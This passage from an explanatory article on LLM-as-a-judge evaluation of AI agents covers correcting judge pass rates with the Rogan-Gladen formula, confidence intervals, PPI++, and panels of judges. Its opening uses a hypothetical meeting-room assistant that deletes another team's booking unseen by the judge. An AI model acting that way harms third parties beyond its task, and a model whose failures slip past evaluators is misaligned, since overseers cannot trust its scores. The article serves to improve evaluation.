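In both studies, the annotators received the same information as the judge, which makes this a fair test of the judge's reasoning. But if that information omits something important, the annotators can't detect the omission either. Suppose the meeting-room assistant deletes another team's meeting and the record shows only the new booking. The judge and all three annotators may then agree that the run passed, despite the serious error.

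The omission may be an accident. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined a process that converts recorded runs into text for a judge. They set four requirements:

- The text must keep all the content that the judge needs.
- The automatic checks must cover everything they are supposed to check.
- A failed check must stop later steps from using the text.
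- The judge must read exactly the version that passed the checks.

In a process with 30 runs, the checks passed and the software copied the files, yet the team found violations of all four requirements. In integration tests, for example, a program standing in for the judge read text from a failed build and from a copy that had changed after the last check.

Missing information can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the share of errors a language-model judge detected rose by 32 percentage points when it received the material used to produce the answer. Giving the judge only a reference did not improve its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and bad outputs), which was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without it.

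A tester can look for such gaps by having people label some runs twice, first using only the judge's inputs and then with access to the full trajectory and the final environment. Where the judge disagrees with the first labels, the error comes from its reasoning. Where people change their labels in the second round, the judge's inputs lack necessary information. The second set of labels should be the reference for correcting scores, because the tester wants to know whether the task actually succeeded.

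### From the judge's pass rate to a success rate

The correction uses only recall and the false positive rate. Let θ be the agent's true success rate, r the judge's recall, f its false positive rate and p the share of runs it passes. The judge passes a share r of the successful runs and a share f of the failed ones, so

p = θ × r + (1 − θ) × f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

or, in words,

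corrected success rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula needs only the judge's error rates, whatever causes the errors, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts for one cause, response length.

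If a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 15% passes 45% of an assistant's runs, the corrected pass rate is (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 40%. If it passes 30% of a weaker assistant's runs, the corrected rate is 20%. The same error rates work for both assistants if the judge recognises each one's successes and failures equally well.

Without the correction, a judge tends to overrate weak agents and underrate strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when

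θ = f / (f + 1 − r)

which is 60% for this judge. It overstates success rates below 60% and understates those above. It also shrinks the gap between agents, here from 20 points to 15.

Ma and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound because Claude passed 34 of the labelled runs, while people passed 44. By the correction formula, the scores are a lower bound only for agents whose true success rate is above about 12%. The correction would barely change their weakest agent's score of 11.6%, but it would raise the score of their best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, from 48.8% to about 65%. This calculation assumes that the same pair of error rates applies to every agent, which may be wrong, and the estimate is very imprecise even if the assumption holds.

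### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate contains sampling error from the runs that the judge scored and from the labels used to estimate its recall and false positive rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of runs the judge scored, m₀ is the number of labelled failures and m₁ is the number of labelled successes. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. (Their published interval adds small adjustments for small samples.)

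Suppose the judge passes 45% of 1,000 runs, and its error rates are estimated from 100 labelled runs (60 failures and 40 successes). Correcting for its errors gives a success rate of 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. An interval that ignores those errors would be 45%, give or take 3 points, which looks much more precise but excludes the corrected estimate.

Increasing the number of judged runs from 1,000 to 10,000 only reduces the margin from 10 points to 9, whereas keeping 1,000 runs and increasing the number of labels from 100 to 400 reduces it to 6. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the Apple benchmark, the same formula gives an interval of roughly 50% to 81%.

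The tester can also choose which runs to label. If the agent usually fails, the judge's errors on failed runs contribute most of the uncertainty, so extra labels are more useful for failures. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten failed and ten successful runs, estimating the judge's error rate on each group, and dividing the remaining labels accordingly. The tester can't know which runs failed before labelling them, but can get more of one group by sampling according to the judge's verdict. The error rates then need the reweighting described earlier.

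A judge with r close to f is useless for correcting scores. The correction divides by r − f, known as Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every error in the estimates. At J = 0, the judge passes good and bad runs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. The corrected pass rate can also fall below zero, for example if a judge with an estimated false positive rate of 15% passes only 10% of the runs. Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0% and 100%, but an impossible estimate is also a reason to check whether the error rates still apply.

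### Prediction-powered inference

In the example with 100 labels, the human labels alone would have given almost the same precision. If the tester had drawn the labelled runs at random and reported that 40% of them succeeded, the margin would also have been about 10 points. The correction adds little because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the success rate directly.

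Prediction-powered inference uses both. It starts with the human result and adjusts it for the difference between the labelled and unlabelled runs:

θ = y + λ × (p_unlabelled − p_labelled)

Here y is the success rate people found in the labelled runs, and the two p terms are the judge's pass rates. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

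Suppose people pass 40% of the labelled runs, and the judge passes 45% of those and 48% of the unlabelled runs, so the unlabelled runs seem slightly better. With the earlier error rates, the best λ is about 0.73 if there are many unlabelled runs, and the estimate is 40 + 0.73 × 3 = 42.2%. With 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs, the margin of error is about 7 points. Without a judge, the tester would need about 200 human labels to get the same margin.

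*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction can be written in the same form, with λ equal to 1/J. Here λ is 1.33, so the correction would give 44%. For a judge with a J near zero, 1/J becomes very large, while the λ in PPI++ shrinks towards zero and leaves the human result almost unchanged.

PPI++ can be inaccurate when the labelled runs don't represent the rest. Suppose the labels come from the first assistant, but the judge's new verdicts are on the weaker one, which succeeds in 20% of its runs while the judge passes 30% of them. PPI++ gives 40 + 0.73 × (30 − 45) = 29%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction because it tolerates a change in the success rate, although it doesn't tolerate a change in the judge's error rates.

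### When a correction keeps the wrong order

Those error rates can differ between agents. In Li's study of coding agents, for example, judges accepted more of the failed changes from stronger agents. The next example uses invented numbers for two assistants, A and B. B is better, but its failures are easier to recognise.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 55% |
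| Judge's recall | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Judge's pass rate | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 55.7% | 49.3% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 50% | 55% |

The judge passes 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 57.5% of A's runs and 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 53.5% of B's, so A appears to be four percentage points ahead.

Now suppose the tester labels 100 runs of each assistant and pools them. The judge accepts about 22 of the 95 failed runs, so the pooled false positive rate is 0.229. Correcting both scores with this rate gives 55.7% for A and 49.3% for B, which increases A's false lead from 4.0 to 6.4 points.

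No pooled correction could have put A and B in the right order. It subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, so the higher score stays higher. Because the divisor is less than 1, the gap also widens. Correcting each score with its own error rates restores the true values: (0.575 − 0.30) / 0.55 = 50% for A and (0.535 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 55% for B.

In practice, the tester has only estimates of the separate rates. With 100 labels per assistant and unlimited judged runs, the five-point difference would have a margin of about 18 points. PPI++ with separate labels would reduce the margin to about 11 points, which is still too wide to show that B is better. Reducing it to five points would take roughly 460 labels per assistant.

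Fiedler found the same kind of reversal in real data, though with single answers instead of agent runs. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology | 95% interval, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 | – |
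| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval excluded the true difference. With separate error rates, the interval no longer excluded the true difference but was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. The judge was too inaccurate, with a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On the maths questions, where J was 0.40 and 0.52, PPI++ came close to the true difference.

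Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out using the same correction for both models, but a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead. A judge can even have the same J for two agents but very different error rates. If its recall and false positive rate are both ten points higher for one agent, J is unchanged, but the judge inflates that agent's pass rate by ten points relative to the other's. Testers should therefore compare recall and the false positive rate separately.

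Fiedler's checklist for reports also includes whether a score is raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, whether models shared those labels, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reduce errors before any correction to the scores. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 20% of failed runs. A majority vote accepts 10.4% of those runs if the judges' errors are independent, but still accepts 20% if all three wrongly accept the same runs. A panel of similar models may therefore cost three times as much as one judge and be no more accurate.

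Apollo Research (2026) tested judges on 2,904 coding trajectories, using datasets built by inserting specific failures into coding sessions. Combining different judges worked better than asking one judge repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score failures as more serious than Claude Sonnet and Opus did. If a score above a threshold triggers a human review, changing the judge would change how many runs people review.

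*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Some correlation is harmless, because two accurate judges will agree whenever both are right. Human labels can distinguish this agreement from shared errors by showing how often two judges accept the same failed run.

Judges can also agree on a ranking but not on the scores. When Ma and colleagues rescored every run with Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen, the rankings of agents barely changed (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). Yet the four judges passed between 28% and 51% of the 100 labelled runs, so a panel's average would depend heavily on which judges the tester included.

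A small amount of human labelling may reduce error more than a large panel of judges does. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a regression model that uses human-labelled datasets to estimate and correct judges' errors. With five such datasets, its largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models. A tester can also treat a panel as a single judge, measure the recall and false positive rate of its majority verdict, and correct the result as before.

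### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google recommended auditing an LLM judge by scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts, and using more than one judge.

Scoring the same output repeatedly measures how stable a judge is, and large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. Small swings don't show that the judge is right, since a judge can be as consistent as the one in Im's study and still be far too lenient. For comparing the judge's scores with people's, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs in the test are good.

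Google suggests giving each of several judges a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. It also suggests running at least two judge models on the same output. If they begin to disagree more often, one may have deteriorated, and the tester can notice this without immediate human review. The tester can't tell from the disagreement alone which judge has changed, and won't notice a problem this way if both become more lenient together.

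A set of labelled runs provides a more direct check on the judge. When a developer updates the judge, the tester can score the same runs with the new version and measure its error rates again without collecting new labels. Checking the judge on a new agent takes more work. The agent may fail in ways that the old runs don't contain, so people have to label some of its runs too.
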